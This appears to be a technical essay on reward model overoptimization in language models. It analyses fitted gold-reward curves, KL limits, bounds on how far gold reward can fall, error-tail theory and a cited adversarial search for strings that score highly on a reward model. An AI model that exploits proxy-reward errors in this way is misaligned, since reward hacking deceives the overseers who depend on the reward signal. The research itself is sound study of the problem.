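Gao and colleagues also fitted the formulas to proxy reward for both best-of-n and RL. The extended curves systematically underestimated proxy reward at higher KL for both methods. For best-of-n, the fitted β was much smaller than for gold reward, as one would expect for a score that keeps rising.

The reason seems to be a bend early in the curve. Proxy reward rises steeply at first, then somewhat less steeply, and eventually appears to grow roughly in proportion to d. When a formula that can only rise and then decline is fitted to this curve, the bend has to be fitted as the start of the decline. A straight line did no better for best-of-n, because the scores curve slightly downwards. Gao and colleagues left the shape of proxy reward as an open problem.

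For best-of-n, a proxy-reward curve fitted with any positive β is false at its far end, although it may look reasonable over the measured range. Proxy reward can only rise with n, but the formula eventually makes it fall. With α = 1 and β = 0.05, for instance, proxy reward would peak at 100 nats and return to zero at 400.

The gold-reward fits could mislead in the same way if gold reward fell steeply for a while and then straightened out. But the failure of the proxy-reward formula also strengthens the case for the gold-reward fits. The high-KL stretch was long enough to expose that error, and it exposed no comparable error for gold reward. The fits deserve some trust slightly beyond their data, but extending them by a factor of a hundred is risky.

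### Two formulas for the same win rates

In a later application, two different declines fit the same measurements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* covers three direct alignment methods: direct preference optimization (DPO), identity preference optimization (IPO) and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC). All three raise the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, compared with the initial policy, using different loss functions for that comparison. A coefficient controls how strongly each method holds the policy near its starting point.

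The researchers trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, using seven values of that coefficient. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries of 256 other posts with the human-written summaries in the dataset, seeing each pair in random order to avoid favouring the first. Win rates rose and then fell as KL grew. In many runs the best model appeared after only a quarter of the training data.

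The points on one of these curves come from the final models of seven runs with different coefficients. A second set of fits adds four intermediate checkpoints per run. Each point is fairly noisy, since a win rate near 50% from 256 comparisons has a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

The RL formula has half the error of a quadratic in KL, which is weak evidence for the formula because the quadratic falls so steeply after its peak. A parabola in KL that starts at zero is symmetric around its peak, so it has lost the entire gain by twice the peak KL, where the best-of-n formula has lost only a sixth and the RL formula less than a tenth. A quadratic in d is a more informative comparison, and the paper reports in a single sentence that it fits about as well as the RL formula.

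A quadratic in d with no constant term is the best-of-n formula, so two formulas that fit the same win rates almost equally well predict losses that differ by a factor of six at a hundred times the peak KL. If the fitted quadratic did include a constant, it had one more coefficient than the RL formula, which makes the similar fit somewhat less impressive, but its decline still has the best-of-n shape.

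These fits also have an odd starting point. The RL formula gives zero at d = 0, which is correct by definition for gold reward. But a win rate against human-written summaries is already above zero there, because the initial policy wins some of the comparisons. The formula as printed for win rates has no constant to account for this, and the paper doesn't mention subtracting the initial win rate.

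Suppose the formula is applied to the raw win rate, and the curve peaks at 60% at a KL of 9 nats. The curve then gives a win rate of 28% at 0.25 nats and 9% at 0.01 nats, although a policy that close to the initial one would win almost exactly as often as the initial one does. This problem is easy to miss because the curve's infinite slope at the origin brings it near plausible values by the first measured point. At 900 nats, the formula gives a win rate of −780%. If the researchers did subtract the initial win rate, moderately negative values would make sense, but −780% would still be impossible.

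The researchers also fitted the RL formula with a different distance on the horizontal axis. They used the square root of an estimated KL from the initial policy to the optimized one, the reverse of the usual direction. This KL weights responses by how often the initial policy produces them. The win rates still rose and fell in much the same pattern. A formula that fits both distances may be describing a general hump shape, which many formulas can produce, more than a specific law of KL.

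The 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no overoptimization, whereas the 1-billion-parameter model began to deteriorate almost immediately under all three methods. When win rates barely decline, the fitted β has to come from how the curve flattens, and the predicted decline isn't based on an observed one.

Newer measurements still do not determine the far end of the curve, because Aouad and colleagues fitted only the height of the peak. Even for that height, two forms fit almost equally well. In their main experiment, the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons explains 99.2% of the variance, and the plain logarithm explains 99.0%.

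## Mathematical limits on KL and on gold reward

A language model with a maximum response length can write only finitely many responses. Each prompt therefore has a largest possible KL and a lowest possible gold reward, whatever the measured points look like, and a formula that predicts gold reward falling without bound must eventually be wrong. These limits can correct the predictions at ten to a thousand times the peak KL only if they lie close enough to the measured range.

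### KL as cross-entropy minus entropy

The definition of KL contains the logarithm of a ratio, log( π(y) / π₀(y) ). Splitting it into two logarithms gives

KL = [ −Σ π(y) log π₀(y) ] − [ −Σ π(y) log π(y) ]

The left bracket is the cross-entropy, which measures how improbable the optimized policy's responses are under the initial policy. The right bracket is the optimized policy's own entropy, which measures how much its responses vary. Before optimization the brackets are equal, so KL is zero.

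In a made-up example, the cross-entropy and the entropy both start at 100 nats. Training moves the policy towards responses that are less likely under the initial policy, which raises the cross-entropy to 150 nats. It also makes the responses less varied, which lowers the entropy to 60 nats. The KL is now 90 nats, of which 50 come from the rise in cross-entropy and 40 from the fall in entropy. Entropy collapse can thus add to the KL even when the individual responses look ordinary.

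Entropy is never negative, so KL cannot exceed the cross-entropy. A policy that always gives the same response y has zero entropy, and its KL is −log π₀(y). KL is largest when y is the least likely response under the initial policy. This maximum is finite because a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability above zero.

Kwa and colleagues used an automated attack, which changes a string token by token, to search for 133-token strings that earn a high score from Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model. The highest-scoring string had a log probability of about −1,340 nats under Llama 2-chat, or −10.1 nats per token. Picking tokens uniformly at random from Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 would give −10.4 nats per token, so the string is only slightly more probable per token under Llama 2-chat than under random choice.

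A policy that started as Llama 2-chat and was trained until it always gave this string would have a KL of 1,340 nats. The maximum KL for 133-token responses is at least that high, and probably higher, because the attack searched for high reward, not low probability.

A policy can also give the string only some of the time. If it does so in a fraction a of its responses and otherwise behaves like the initial policy, its KL is close to

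a · (log a + 1,340)

For a = 1%, this is 13.35 nats. The average proxy reward rises by less than 0.03, so an optimizer gains almost nothing from this change. Best-of-n would need 1.7 million samples per prompt to reach the same nominal KL, and it would normally find responses that score far better. A KL of 13 nats can therefore come from a moderate change in every response or an extreme change in one response out of a hundred.

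### Longer responses and the unit of KL

The KL of a whole response is the sum, over its tokens, of the KL between the two policies' next-token probabilities, averaged over the texts that the optimized policy writes. The maximum KL is therefore higher for longer responses.

In the RL example with α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, gold reward peaks at 20 nats, so a hundred times the peak KL is 2,000 nats. To reach that, a 133-token response would have to average 15 nats per token, 1.5 times as much as the adversarial string. A 1,000-token response would need 2 nats per token, and a 10,000-token response would need 0.2. The formulas don't include response length, so they predict the same gold reward in all three cases. It seems doubtful that a drift of 0.2 nats per token would damage a long answer as much as 15 nats per token would damage a short one.

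Training software often reports KL per token, and confusing this with KL per response can misplace a run on the curve by a factor of hundreds. Kwa and colleagues define KL as an average over tokens, but their proof for language models in the same paper sums it over the response. One of their PPO runs has a target KL of 0.5 and responses of up to 256 tokens. If the target is per response, the policy stays 0.5 nats from its starting point. If it is per token, the distance can reach 128 nats, six times the peak KL in the RL example.

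If all responses have the same length, changing the unit only rescales the curve, but response length can change during training. If a policy learns to write answers four times as long at the same KL per token, its KL per response quadruples and d doubles, but its position on a per-token KL axis doesn't change. Gao and colleagues mention seeing optimized policies in other experiments write very long answers where a short one would have been better.

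### Where the KL of best-of-n levels off

The KL of best-of-n cannot exceed the negative log probability of the response with the highest proxy reward. The usual expression for it, log n − (n − 1)/n, grows without bound as n increases. Beirami and colleagues worked out how much this expression overestimates the true KL.

Let F(y) be the probability that one sample from the initial policy scores no higher than y on the proxy, and let F⁻(y) be the probability that it scores strictly lower. The best of n samples scores no higher than y only if all n of them do, which has probability F(y)ⁿ. If no two responses have the same score, best-of-n therefore returns y with probability

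F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

For the top-scoring response, F is 1 and F⁻ is 1 − ε, where ε is the response's probability under the initial policy. Best-of-n returns this response with probability 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is close to 1 once n is several times 1/ε. As n grows further, KL approaches −log ε and gold reward approaches the response's gold score.

The table gives values computed for a prompt with 1,000 equally likely responses.

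| n | log n − (n − 1)/n | Actual KL |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 6.9 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 6.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 6.9 |

The expression is accurate until n is about as large as the number of responses. After that it keeps growing, while the actual KL stays at log 1,000. Beirami and colleagues prove that for large n the gap between the two grows at least roughly as fast as log(nε). They also prove that the gap is at most 2n(n − 1)δ if no response has a probability above δ. This upper bound is very loose. At n = 100 in the table's example, it is 20 nats, while the actual gap is less than 0.001.

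Gao and colleagues calculated the KL of best-of-n from the expression, so the overshoot affects their 2022 measurements. The error is negligible for long, open-ended answers, since any single response has a very low probability, but it could be large for a riddle with a two-word answer. If the top-scoring answer has a probability of one in a thousand, the point plotted at 10 nats belongs at 6.9. Such prompts stretch the measured curve to the right, so the true decline per nat would be somewhat steeper than the fitted one.

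Researchers can check this by looking up the initial policy's probability ε for the response that best-of-n actually selected. Beirami and colleagues propose the estimate

log( (1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ) / ε )

which is close to log n when ε is tiny and close to −log ε when n is large. On average it is never below the true KL. They conjecture the same for a tighter version, after tens of thousands of numerical tests but without a proof.

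### The lowest possible gold reward

A gold reward model is a fixed network that scores a finite set of strings, so it has a lowest score, and no policy's average gold reward can be lower than that. The "unbounded loss of utility" in the 2022 paper therefore cannot literally happen in that paper's setup.

This floor matters only if the curves predict scores below it. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the lowest gold score for any string is 10 standard deviations below the initial policy's average. The best-of-n example with α = 0.8 and β = 0.2 predicts an average below that from 87 nats on, and the RL example from about 1,700 nats on, or 84 times its peak KL. An attack like the one by Kwa and colleagues, aimed at lowering the gold score instead of raising the proxy score, would show how bad the worst strings can be.

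With right-or-wrong scoring the floor is known and close. A policy that starts with 40% correct answers can lose 40 percentage points and no more. If the initial accuracy is p, the standard deviation of the score is √(p(1 − p)), which puts the floor

√( p / (1 − p) )

standard deviations below the start. For p = 0.4 this is 0.82. The RL example reaches −0.82 at about 250 nats, so for such a task its prediction becomes impossible at 12 times the peak KL.

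This floor limits how far accuracy can fall, but a policy can reach it at a small KL. For example, a policy that samples from the initial policy and keeps only wrong answers has an accuracy of zero at a KL of −log 0.6, or 0.51 nats.

### A bound on how fast gold reward can move

Linking the fall to KL takes one more inequality. Choose any function f of the response and give each response the weight π₀(y) · exp f(y). Dividing the weights by their sum Z turns them into probabilities. The KL of the policy π from this reweighted distribution works out as

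KL − (average of f under π) + log Z

where KL on its own still means the distance from the initial policy. No KL is ever negative, so

average of f under π ≤ KL + log Z

This is the entropy inequality. Now let f be t times the gold reward, where t is a positive number. Gold reward averages zero under the initial policy. It is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if log Z is at most t²σ²/2 for every t, positive or negative. For a normal distribution the two are equal and σ is the standard deviation. Substituting this and dividing by t gives

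average gold reward ≤ KL/t + tσ²/2

This holds for every positive t, so it holds for the one that makes the right-hand side smallest, t = √(2·KL)/σ. Both terms then equal σ√(KL/2), and their sum is

average gold reward ≤ σ√(2·KL)

Repeating the steps with the negative of the gold reward gives the limit on the fall:

average gold reward ≥ −σ√(2·KL)

With σ = 1, gold reward lies between −2 and 2 at a KL of 2 nats, between −10 and 10 at 50 nats, and between −20 and 20 at 200 nats.

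Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, states the bound in both directions and notes that a better algorithm cannot exceed it. The bound applies to best-of-n, PPO and direct alignment methods. Aouad and colleagues use its upper half for the KL-dependent part of their ceiling.

If gold reward is normally distributed, a policy that weights each response by exp(−t · gold reward) reaches the lower bound exactly. But that policy is designed to lower gold reward. Overoptimization raises proxy reward and lowers gold reward as a side effect, so gold reward should normally fall much more slowly.

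The upper bound has a sharper version. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, consider a policy that maximizes reward minus λ times KL. They show that its gain in reward is exactly

λ · ( KL from π to π₀ + KL from π₀ to π )

For the optimal policy, log(π/π₀) equals reward/λ minus a constant. Averaging both sides under π, then under π₀, and subtracting shows that the gain in mean reward over π₀ equals λ times the sum of the KL divergences in the two directions. The paper calls the square-root bound unachievable, which is too strong, since a normally distributed reward achieves it. For an actual reward model, the exact limit can be lower, and it levels off once the policy produces only the highest-scoring response.

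In experiments on safety and summarization, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that best-of-n came close to the exact limit, while PPO and GRPO, a related method that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt, stayed well below it. RL that uses KL this inefficiently to raise the reward it is trained on is unlikely to lower a different reward efficiently, which is another reason to expect real RL curves to stay far above the lower bound.

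They also derive what happens to one reward when the policy is optimal for another. With w = exp(proxy/λ), divided by its average under the initial policy, the change in gold reward is

covariance of gold reward and w under the initial policy

Gold reward ends up below its starting level exactly when this covariance is negative. The formula can in principle give an entire gold-reward curve from samples of the initial policy, without any training, but the log N limit on reweighting N samples applies here too, so even a million samples per prompt reach only 14 nats.

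### Heavier tails permit a faster fall

The square root in the bound comes from how rare very bad responses are. A policy can push its average gold reward below −x by restricting itself to responses that score below −x. The resulting KL is the negative logarithm of their total probability. If gold reward is normally distributed, that probability is roughly exp(−x²/2σ²), so the KL grows with the square of x, and a given KL allows a fall of about σ√(2·KL). If the tail is exponential, with a probability of roughly exp(−x/c), the KL is x/c and the fall is c · KL.

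Mroueh covers the exponential case with a weaker condition, called sub-gamma, under which log Z is at most

t²σ² / ( 2(1 − ct) )

and only for t below 1/c. In the derivation above, the term KL/t could be made small by choosing a large t. With t capped at 1/c, it always exceeds c · KL, and the bound in either direction becomes

σ√(2·KL) + c · KL

With σ = 1 and c = 0.2, gold reward can fall by 20 standard deviations at 50 nats, twice as far as without the linear term. At 2,000 nats it can fall by 463 standard deviations, seven times as far as without that term. Kwa and colleagues prove that KL sets no limit when the tails are heavier than exponential.

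The lower tail limits how far gold reward can fall. Kwa and colleagues used Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly normal but had a left skew, with low scores stretching out further than high ones. A sample of that size contains hardly any responses rarer than one in 16,000, or about 10 nats. Using σ√(2·KL) with σ = 1 at hundreds of nats therefore assumes that the tail stays thin among responses that nobody has sampled.

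A safer choice of σ is half the range of the scores, because any score with a finite range is sub-Gaussian with σ at most half that range. For a gold model whose scores run from −10 to 10, this gives σ = 10. The lower bound then reaches the minimum score of −10 at a KL of half a nat, so it adds no information at larger KL.

Mroueh also offers an explanation for the decline in gold reward. Suppose the proxy overrates responses by an amount that grows at least in proportion to KL, at a rate δ. Gold reward is then at most

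σ√(2·KL) − δ · KL

(Strictly, the subtracted KL is that of a policy optimized for gold reward under the same penalty.) This upper limit has the same form as the best-of-n formula, with α = σ√2 and β = δ. However, the decline follows directly from the assumption, which cannot hold at every distance. If the two KLs are equal and gold reward has the same σ as the proxy, the upper limit falls below the lower bound once d exceeds 2√2 · σ/δ.

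A limit on the proxy's errors rules out a large fall in gold reward more directly. If the proxy's score is never off by more than e, a policy that has gained proxy reward can lose at most 2e of gold reward, because the proxy overrates the final responses by at most e and underrates the initial ones by at most e. A very large loss therefore requires very large errors, and since the loss is an average over responses, the policy has to produce responses with such errors regularly.

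### Both formulas against the lower bound

Gold scores in the 2022 experiments have unit variance, so σ is at least 1, and σ = 1 gives the tightest bound. The coefficients below are illustrative.

A best-of-n curve that peaks at 6.25 nats with a height of 1 has α = 0.8 and β = 0.16. It meets the lower bound where

0.8d − 0.16d² = −√2 · d

Dividing by d gives d = (0.8 + 1.41)/0.16 = 13.8, a KL of about 190 nats. This is 30 times the KL at which gold reward peaks, and the formula predicts a gold reward of −19.6 there. If gold reward is sub-Gaussian with σ = 1, the formula predicts larger losses beyond that point than any policy could produce.

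An RL curve that peaks at 25 nats with a height of 1 has α = 0.52 and β = 0.2. It meets the bound where

log d = (0.52 + 1.41)/0.2 = 9.68

This is a d of 16,000 and a KL of 256 million nats, about ten million times the peak KL.

| KL as a multiple of the peak KL | Best-of-n formula | Lower bound for best-of-n | RL formula | Lower bound for RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −3.7 | −11 | −0.48 | −22 |
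| 30 | −19.0 | −19.4 | −3.8 | −39 |
| 100 | −80 | −35 | −13 | −71 |
| 1,000 | −937 | −112 | −78 | −224 |

The lower bound divided by d is a constant −1.41. The best-of-n formula divided by d falls linearly with d and soon crosses that value, but the RL formula divided by d falls only with log d, so it crosses much later. The RL crossing is also much more sensitive to σ. Doubling σ moves the best-of-n crossing from 190 to about 510 nats, and the RL crossing from 256 million to about 350 trillion nats.

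For best-of-n, the bound rules out the predictions at 100 and 1,000 times the peak KL, but sampling could never have reached those KL values. A linear term with c ≥ 0.16 would also allow the whole best-of-n curve again, at least until the curve reached the lowest gold score.

For RL, the other limits take effect long before the square-root bound does. If the lowest possible gold score is −10, this RL curve falls below it at about 1,900 nats, 75 times its peak KL. If responses have 133 tokens and the least likely response is about as improbable as the adversarial string, KL cannot exceed 1,340 nats, or 54 times the peak KL, where the formula predicts a gold reward of −7.2. To reach 256 million nats at the same 10 nats per token, a response would have to be about 25 million tokens long.

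## Theories of what unlimited optimization does to gold reward

The limits on KL and on gold scores allow very different curves. Theorists have derived four outcomes for gold reward as optimization grows ever stronger: it can keep rising, return to the initial policy's level, plateau above that level, or fall below it. Their predictions differ mainly because they make different assumptions about the proxy's errors, where an error is a response's proxy reward minus its gold reward.

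### Continued growth with independent, light-tailed errors

If errors are independent and normally distributed, gold reward keeps rising by a fixed fraction of each increase in proxy reward, as in the noise model behind α. Gao and colleagues show that this fraction stays about the same when errors are not normal but stay within a narrow range, as long as gold reward is normal.

This fraction can be turned into a curve in d. The most KL-efficient policy weights each response by exp(t · proxy reward). If s² is the sum of the variances of gold reward and error, this policy raises average proxy reward by ts² and has a KL of t²s²/2. Eliminating t gives

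gold reward = d · √2 · Var(gold) / √( Var(gold) + Var(error) )

This is the best-of-n formula or the RL formula with β = 0. If both variances are 1, gold reward is d and proxy reward is 2d, so a policy at 100 nats would have a gold reward ten standard deviations above the initial policy's.

Kwa and colleagues extend the result to other light-tailed errors. They consider the policy that maximizes proxy reward minus λ times KL, and state that its expected gold reward grows without limit as λ goes to zero, provided that the errors are independent of gold reward and that gold reward has no upper bound. Their printed proof is circular, because its last step takes the infinite limit for granted. But the result has a short direct proof. The optimal policy weights each response by

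exp(proxy/λ) = exp(gold/λ) · exp(error/λ)

Since the error is independent of gold reward, the last factor has the same average at every level of gold reward. It therefore cancels, and gold reward is distributed exactly as if the policy had been optimized for gold reward with the same λ. The only harm from the errors is that they use up KL without raising gold reward. Gold reward never falls as λ decreases, because lowering λ shifts weight towards responses with higher gold reward.

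The direct proof works only if exp(error/λ) has a finite average for every λ. An error with an exponential tail doesn't meet this condition, even though it isn't heavy-tailed under the usual definition.

### Return to the starting level with heavy-tailed errors

With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can greatly raise its proxy reward while barely increasing its KL. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed distribution, there is another with an arbitrarily high average and an arbitrarily small KL from the original. They pick a threshold t and give all values above it a total probability of c/t. As t grows, the average rises by at least about c, while the KL shrinks to zero.

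If errors are heavy-tailed and real quality is normally distributed, a policy needs much less KL to raise its average error through rare, extreme errors than to raise real quality. For example, if an error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, a policy that produces errors above 1,000 in 1% of its responses raises the average error by about 15, at a KL of 0.15 nats. Producing errors above a million in one response out of 100,000 gives the same gain at a KL of 0.0003 nats. If the error were standard normal, producing errors above 1,000 in 1% of responses would take 5,000 nats. By the σ√(2·KL) bound, raising normally distributed quality by 15 standard deviations takes at least 112 nats.

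The theorem applies to language models because the reward depends only on the finished response, and a policy can produce any distribution over responses by setting its next-token probabilities. If the proxy is heavy-tailed and gold reward is light-tailed, there are policies with arbitrarily high proxy reward, KL close to zero, and gold reward no better than the initial policy's.

This result does not cover large KL, and it shows only that such policies exist, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that when a run maximizes proxy reward minus a KL penalty, both terms are more likely to go to infinity, which could still allow gold reward to grow. They are more pessimistic about runs that hold KL at a fixed value. Such a run can increase proxy reward by making its rare exploits more extreme, but it must then reduce KL elsewhere. Giving up ordinary quality sacrifices less proxy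 reward than making the exploits rarer, so they expect gold reward to end near its starting level. This part of their argument is informal.

Another of their theorems does apply at large KL. Suppose an optimizer keeps only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, and the threshold rises without limit. The KL then rises without limit too. Gold reward returns to its starting level under three conditions:

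- The errors are independent of gold reward.
- They are subexponential, a slightly stronger property than being heavy-tailed. It means that when the sum of two errors is very large, one of them is almost always responsible.
- The upper tail of gold reward is lighter than that of the errors by more than a factor of t.

Responses of ordinary quality with a huge error are then far more common than responses of fairly high quality with a fairly large error.

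An invented example shows how much average gold reward depends on the tail of the error. Gold reward is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so its average starts at zero. The error is independent of gold reward. It is either normal or exponential with a standard deviation of 1, or follows the 1/x³ rule with a standard deviation of 0.87. The table shows average gold reward among the responses kept.

| Share of responses kept | KL in nats | Normal error | Exponential error | 1/x³ error |
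|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.7 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| 1 in 10 | 2.3 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.29 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.03 |

With normal errors, gold reward climbs to the maximum. With exponential errors, it levels off at 0.76, because raising the threshold reduces the numbers of good and bad responses by the same factor. With heavy-tailed errors, it rises and then falls back to zero. The three error distributions have similar spreads, and under weak selection the proxy with heavy-tailed errors looks like the best one.

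### Tests of the tails of two reward models

A reward model's scores have a finite range, so strictly speaking their distribution cannot have heavy tails. A heavy-tailed distribution is still a useful approximation if it describes the scores well over the range that an optimizer can reach.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a Pythia-based model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 uniformly random tokens. The Pythia-based model's scores looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores for 16,000 Llama responses.

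Starling's scores on random tokens were harder to interpret. They were skewed to the right and had heavier tails than a normal distribution, and one outlier in the plot could indicate a heavy tail. The Hill estimator, which measures how slowly a tail decays, was about 0.2 for the higher values. A steady value of 0.2 would indicate a power law with an exponent of 5, but the estimate fluctuated, and Kwa and colleagues consider it consistent with a light tail. They give more weight to the Llama responses because a chat model is a more realistic starting point than random tokens.

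Samples of this size miss the rarest responses, so Kwa and colleagues also ran the adversarial search described earlier. It found no enormous score. Its best string scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model. But the search covered only a tiny part of the possible strings, and a stronger attack might find a higher score.

The tests also measured rewards, while the theorems about gold reward depend on errors. A light-tailed reward makes light-tailed errors likely but does not guarantee them, because heavy-tailed errors could cancel out heavy-tailed gold reward. I think the tests are fair evidence against extreme errors in two reward models of that period, but weak evidence about other kinds of reward. For example, a trading agent rewarded with its profits has a heavy-tailed reward because financial returns are heavy-tailed.

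### A plateau set by the amount of preference data

Aouad and colleagues derive an upper bound on the gain in gold reward from the information available to the proxy. The bound, σ√(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))), stops rising once the KL budget K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), which grows logarithmically with the number of comparisons M.

Their model has one large pool of possible responses, whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response in the pool is a candidate answer to a given prompt with probability p. If p is 1, every comparison helps with every prompt, but if p is 0.001, only about one in a thousand of the compared responses is relevant to a given prompt. Aouad and colleagues describe p as a stylized measure of how well preference data carries over between prompts.

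The KL part of the ceiling is the square-root bound. The data part has a similar proof:

1. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average.
2. The gain therefore cannot exceed the average of Z, where Z is the largest amount by which any compared candidate beats the mean, or zero if none does.
3. For any positive t, exp(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of exp(t · excess) over the compared candidates, where the excess is a candidate's gold reward minus the mean. There are at most 2pM such candidates on average, and each term averages exp(t²σ²/2). The average of exp(tZ) is therefore at most (1 + 2pM) · exp(t²σ²/2).
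4. The average of a logarithm is never larger than the logarithm of the average. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

average of Z ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2

With the best choice of t, the right-hand side becomes σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). With p = 1, this ceiling is 3.8σ for 600 comparisons and 5.2σ for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises it by only 37%. With p = 0.001, the ceiling for 300,000 comparisons drops to 3.6σ.

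A ceiling on gold reward would not by itself prevent it from falling. The plateau depends on assuming an ideal proxy, which scores each response by its expected gold reward. This proxy gives an average score to every response it has no information about, so optimization does not favor unfamiliar responses. Real reward models, however, can give an unfamiliar response a very high score.

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and had the gold model label 300 pairs per prompt. They trained proxies of three sizes on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts.

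With noise-free labels, the square root of log M fitted significantly better than log M for the two larger proxies. For the smallest proxy, its advantage was tiny and far from statistically significant, and with noisy labels log M fitted that proxy slightly better. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse throughout. The experiment therefore shows clearly that the peak grows slowly with data, but less clearly which slow function it follows.

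The fits also support the theory less than they appear to. At p = 1, the data part of the ceiling passes the experiment's largest KL of 8 nats at about 1,500 comparisons, so adding more comparisons should not raise the ceiling further. But the measured peaks kept rising up to 300,000 comparisons, which the data part can explain only if p is below about 0.5%. Taken literally, the model would predict no gain, because none of the responses to the 128 new prompts appeared in a comparison. The proxies succeeded by generalizing from one response to another, which is not part of the model.

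### Why a loss below the start requires dependent errors

Proxy errors that are independent of gold reward can eliminate the whole gain in gold reward, but they cannot make the gain negative. This holds for both light and heavy tails, and for any optimizer that gives more weight to responses with higher proxy reward. Best-of-n, selection above a threshold and the optimal policy under a KL penalty all do this.

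Let w be the weight, divided by its average under the initial policy. The change in gold reward is the covariance of gold reward and w under the initial policy, the same expression that Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive for the KL-penalized policy. Now group the responses by gold reward and let h(v) be the average weight of those with gold reward v:

h(v) = average of w(v + error)

Because the error is independent of gold reward, its distribution is the same for every v. Raising v therefore raises proxy reward across the whole group, and h(v) cannot fall. For two responses drawn at random, with gold rewards v and v′, the product

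(v − v′) · (h(v) − h(v′))

is then never negative. Its average is twice the covariance, so the covariance isn't negative either, and gold reward cannot end below its starting level.

A negative gold reward therefore requires errors that depend on gold reward, but those errors need not be heavy-tailed or even biased. Suppose gold reward is standard normal and the proxy equals gold reward for every response above −1. For the rest, the worst 16%, the proxy adds a normal error with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2. The proxy is unbiased at every level of gold reward, but selecting on it has the following effect.

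| Proxy reward above | KL in nats | Average gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 7.5 | −1.0 |
| 5 | 9.1 | −1.3 |

At first, selection favours good responses. But responses with a gold reward above 4 are rarer than bad responses whose errors inflate their proxy scores, so beyond that point most of the selected responses are bad. As the threshold rises further, gold reward settles at −1, the highest value in the group with errors. With this made-up proxy, gold reward rises, falls below its starting value and levels off, all within 10 nats.

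Kwa and colleagues give a related example in which the errors affect only responses of middling quality, with gold rewards between −1 and 1. They use it to show that unbiased, light-tailed errors do not guarantee that gold reward keeps growing. They put the limit of gold reward at 0, but it should be 1, because very high thresholds favour the best responses within the affected group. Their conclusion still holds. In both examples, the limit depends on the quality of the responses that can have the largest errors.

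Errors that depend on gold reward do not always cause a loss. In the model by Aouad and colleagues, the ideal proxy underrates the best responses and overrates the worst ones, but optimizing it is still safe on average.

Averaging several proxies can remove some of the harmful errors. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the gap in gold reward between the policy optimized for the average of n proxies and the gold-optimal policy shrinks like 1/√n. The theorem holds λ fixed and assumes that the errors cancel across proxies. If every proxy overrates long answers, averaging leaves that error in place.

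### Neglected features that compete for resources

In the model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), errors depend on quality because the proxy leaves out some features that matter and all features draw on the same limited resources. Once those resources are all in use, the optimizer can improve the measured features only by taking resources from the neglected ones. According to Gao and colleagues, in toy environments the model produces curves very similar to theirs.

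A simple example shows how this makes gold reward rise and then fall. A writer has a fixed amount of effort to spend on detail and accuracy. Gold reward is the logarithm of the effort spent on detail plus the logarithm of the effort spent on accuracy, while the proxy counts only detail. At the start, the writer spends a quarter of the effort on each and leaves half unused.

| Effort on detail | Effort on accuracy | Change in proxy reward | Change in gold reward |
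|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 25% | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 90% | 10% | 1.28 | 0.36 |
| 99% | 1% | 1.38 | −1.84 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1.39 | −4.14 |

While there is unused effort, proxy and gold reward rise together. Once it runs out, tiny gains in proxy reward cause growing losses in gold reward. Between the last two rows, proxy reward rises by 0.01 and gold reward falls by 2.3.

Gold reward has no floor in this example because the logarithm goes to minus infinity as accuracy goes to zero. If an answer with no accuracy received a low but finite score, the loss would be limited. Competition for resources explains why gold reward falls, but it can fall without limit only if neglecting a feature can lower it without limit. This can't happen when the gold reward model has a minimum score.

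### Proxies that carry too little information

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) derives a loss that arises when the proxy reward contains too little information about the true reward. The agent in the paper knows its environment perfectly and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The paper shows how many bits about the true reward the proxy must contain for the result to be acceptable.

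They compare two levels of expected true reward. The baseline is the best level achievable by a policy chosen without knowledge of the environment or the true reward. For example, a robot with an untrained controller falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The other is the level a highly capable agent achieves when it maximizes a reward function chosen without knowledge of the true one. This level is much lower in the cases they have in mind, because the agent rearranges the world in pursuit of an arbitrary goal. They call an outcome catastrophic if expected true reward falls below some threshold T between the two levels.

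The theorem gives a minimum for the information in a proxy whose optimization keeps true reward at T or above:

bits ≥ (1/a) · [ T log₂(T/v) + (1 − T) log₂((1 − T)/(1 − v)) ]

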